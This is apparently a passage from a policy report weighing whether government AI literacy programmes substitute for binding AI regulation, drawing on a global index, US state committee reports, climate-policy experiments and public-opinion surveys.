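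These counts probably understate protection somewhat, because a survey of AI policy can miss general laws, such as those on unfair dismissal or child abuse, that apply whether or not AI is involved. For online violence against women, for example, Adams and colleagues accepted general laws only if they had evidence that someone was applying them to AI.

In his foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar blames funders as well as governments. He admits that his field favours literacy campaigns partly because they are "less contested", and writes that funders are slower to support efforts to win redress for people AI has harmed, set up independent oversight, or make governments disclose their own AI systems. He warns that "recognition begins to stand in for remedy" once nearly every government can point to some commitment.

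Dhar is a funder, which makes the charge more credible. But he gives no figures on grants, and he also offers a competing explanation in his foreword. He writes that governments in poorer countries often leave their rules non-binding because they depend on foreign technology and have little bargaining power over the companies that supply it. If that is the main obstacle, cancelling literacy campaigns in those countries wouldn't lead to more binding laws.

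### What American state committees proposed

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined what policymakers recommend when they study AI's risks, using reports from 18 US states whose governors or legislatures had set up committees on AI. Improving AI literacy was one of the main remedies the committees recommended. Connecticut's committee suggested a "citizens AI academy", and New Jersey's wanted agencies to promote digital literacy and "increased exposure to AI tools and resources".

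The committees often listed remedies, including literacy, separately from the risks they were supposed to reduce, which makes the recommendations hard to judge. Forty-four per cent of the reports mentioned fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, but more exposure to AI tools won't necessarily help anyone recognise a cloned voice. No report discussed AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48 per cent of the research Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison did.

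Vermont comes closest to the critics' description. Its task force recommended programmes to make students, teachers and the public more aware of AI, and did not recommend new state regulation specific to AI "at this time". But it reported in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Texas's advisory council, reporting in 2024, proposed compulsory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both companies and government. Many committees also called for human oversight, privacy and transparency, so literacy was rarely the only remedy they proposed.

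Companies were heavily represented in some of these discussions. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. That fits the theory that business steers governments towards education, but doesn't prove it. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Those states may have cared more about AI to begin with, but there is no sign that recommending courses stopped them from legislating.

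### Does offering a course weaken support for rules?

The critics are right only if teaching people makes regulation less likely, for example by persuading voters that somebody has dealt with the problem. A government could teach a lot and regulate little without one causing the other.

Experiments on climate policy suggest that teaching people can take the place of protecting them. Chater and Loewenstein describe a 2019 study in which people who learned of a small measure to encourage green energy use became less supportive of a carbon tax. When the researchers explained how little the measure would achieve, support for the tax rose. In Japan, households that a researcher asked to list their own energy-saving actions were also less supportive of a carbon tax.

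Other experiments have found no such effect. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments involving about 300 people in Iran and more than 900 in Australia. In the second, Australians rated eight individual actions, rated eight government policies or took a science quiz. Those who had seen only individual actions supported government policies as much as the others did, and participants generally saw little conflict between the two approaches.

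None of these experiments involved AI. Most tested members of the public, although one study in the 2019 research included policymakers. Governments may also delay regulation for reasons unrelated to opinion. Ministers have limited time, so launching a course could delay a bill. Money is less of a problem because courses are cheap. Canada's literacy initiative costs 13 million Canadian dollars, about a quarter of what its AI Safety Institute will get, so cancelling it would free up little money for a regulator. The 2019 research also suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is to tell learners what the course can't protect them from and who is responsible for the rest.

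### Rules need people who can use them

Defenders of education reply that a law protects people only if someone notices a breach, complains about it and persuades an official who understands the complaint. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regular, practical training keeps human oversight of high-risk systems "meaningful rather than symbolic". If staff at a benefits office can't question a fraud score, for example, a better law won't make the office any less likely to break it.

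This is a strong argument for training officials, buyers and judges. It is weaker for public courses, because most of them don't teach people how to complain. *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge* (Lund and Teel, 2026) examines four published frameworks, including those from UNESCO, the US Department of Labor, and the European Commission with the OECD. It concludes that all four train people to use AI carefully but none seriously prepares them to help govern it. That seems a little harsh on UNESCO, whose framework teaches pupils that people must answer for what AI does. The criticism is fair to the Department of Labor's text-message course, which teaches people to check a chatbot's answers but not how to challenge a decision someone else's AI has made about them.

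*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that AI literacy is "insufficient on its own", because people affected by a decision also need a way to get reasons and help. Only 58 countries in the Global Index have a framework on redress for harm from AI, and only 24 require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. In countries without that disclosure requirement, even well-taught citizens may never find out that there was an automated decision they could challenge.

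### Harms that regulators struggle to reach

Teaching people can help protect them from criminals who would ignore a ban on cloning voices without consent. A gang in another country that clones a grandchild's voice won't register its software or answer a regulator's letters, and the person who picks up the phone may be the last one able to stop the fraud.

But the gang still needs a phone network to carry the call and a bank to receive the money, and regulators can set rules for both. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, which helps people who never took a course or who panicked and forgot it. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly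 negligent. A government that has warned everyone about cloned voices may therefore make it easier for a bank to call a victim careless.

The Gambia has combined teaching and protection in its response to online harm. According to Adams and colleagues, its policy on protecting children and vulnerable people gives duties to internet providers, mobile networks and the police. The government also launched a nationwide campaign against false information in January 2025.

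### Does understanding build support for regulation?

People who know more about AI tend to support regulating it more, as do people who see it as a high risk. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found this in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey can't show that teaching people about AI would change their minds, because people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

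What a course teaches probably matters too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. A lesson that only covers writing prompts doesn't give people that reason to support regulation.

A bigger difficulty with this reply is that the public already agrees. Average support for regulation is well above the midpoint in all seven countries, so majorities don't need much persuading. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of policies, those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach furthest from what people want, including Americans. Where a government already ignores public opinion, making the public better informed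 may not change much.

### Do countries that teach more protect less?

In the Global Index, regions with more AI literacy programmes also tend to have more protections for children and workers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if education were replacing protection. The table shows the share of countries in each region that have a literacy programme and the share that have each kind of protective framework. It leaves out Northern America because the index covers only two countries there.

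| Region | Literacy programme | Children's rights | Labour protection | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 75% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| South and Central America | 71% | 43% | 43% | 21% |
| Asia and Oceania | 70% | 47% | 13% | 30% |
| Africa | 54% | 15% | 5% | 33% |
| Middle East | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Caribbean | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The three regions where literacy programmes are most common are also the top three for protecting children and workers. Redress doesn't follow this pattern, since the Middle East does fairly well on it with few programmes and South and Central America does badly with many. The figures imply that at least 17 of the 32 European countries have both a literacy programme and a children's rights framework.

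Many countries still teach people about AI without protecting them from it. In Africa, 21 countries have an AI literacy programme and only two have a labour protection framework, so at least 19 have the first without the second. Adding up the same calculation for every region shows that at least 48 countries worldwide teach AI literacy but have no framework to protect workers from AI. At least 32 teach it without a framework for children's rights, and at least 30 without one for redress.

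The critics are right that people in many countries get lessons without legal protection, but the evidence doesn't show that the lessons replace the protection. Richer governments can afford more of both, which could hide a trade-off in the regional figures. Counting existing policies also can't reveal whether a government would have passed a law if it hadn't had a course to announce. The EU's recent changes don't look like a trade-off, since one law both softened employers' duty to train their staff and postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

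Researchers could test the idea better with the index's country data by comparing countries of similar income with and without a literacy programme, leaving out protections that come from EU law. They should avoid the index's "Labour and Skills" score, because it adds teaching and protection together. The next edition will cover October 2025 to September 2027. If countries that already had programmes in 2025 add fewer protections during that period than similar countries without programmes, the critics will have much better evidence.
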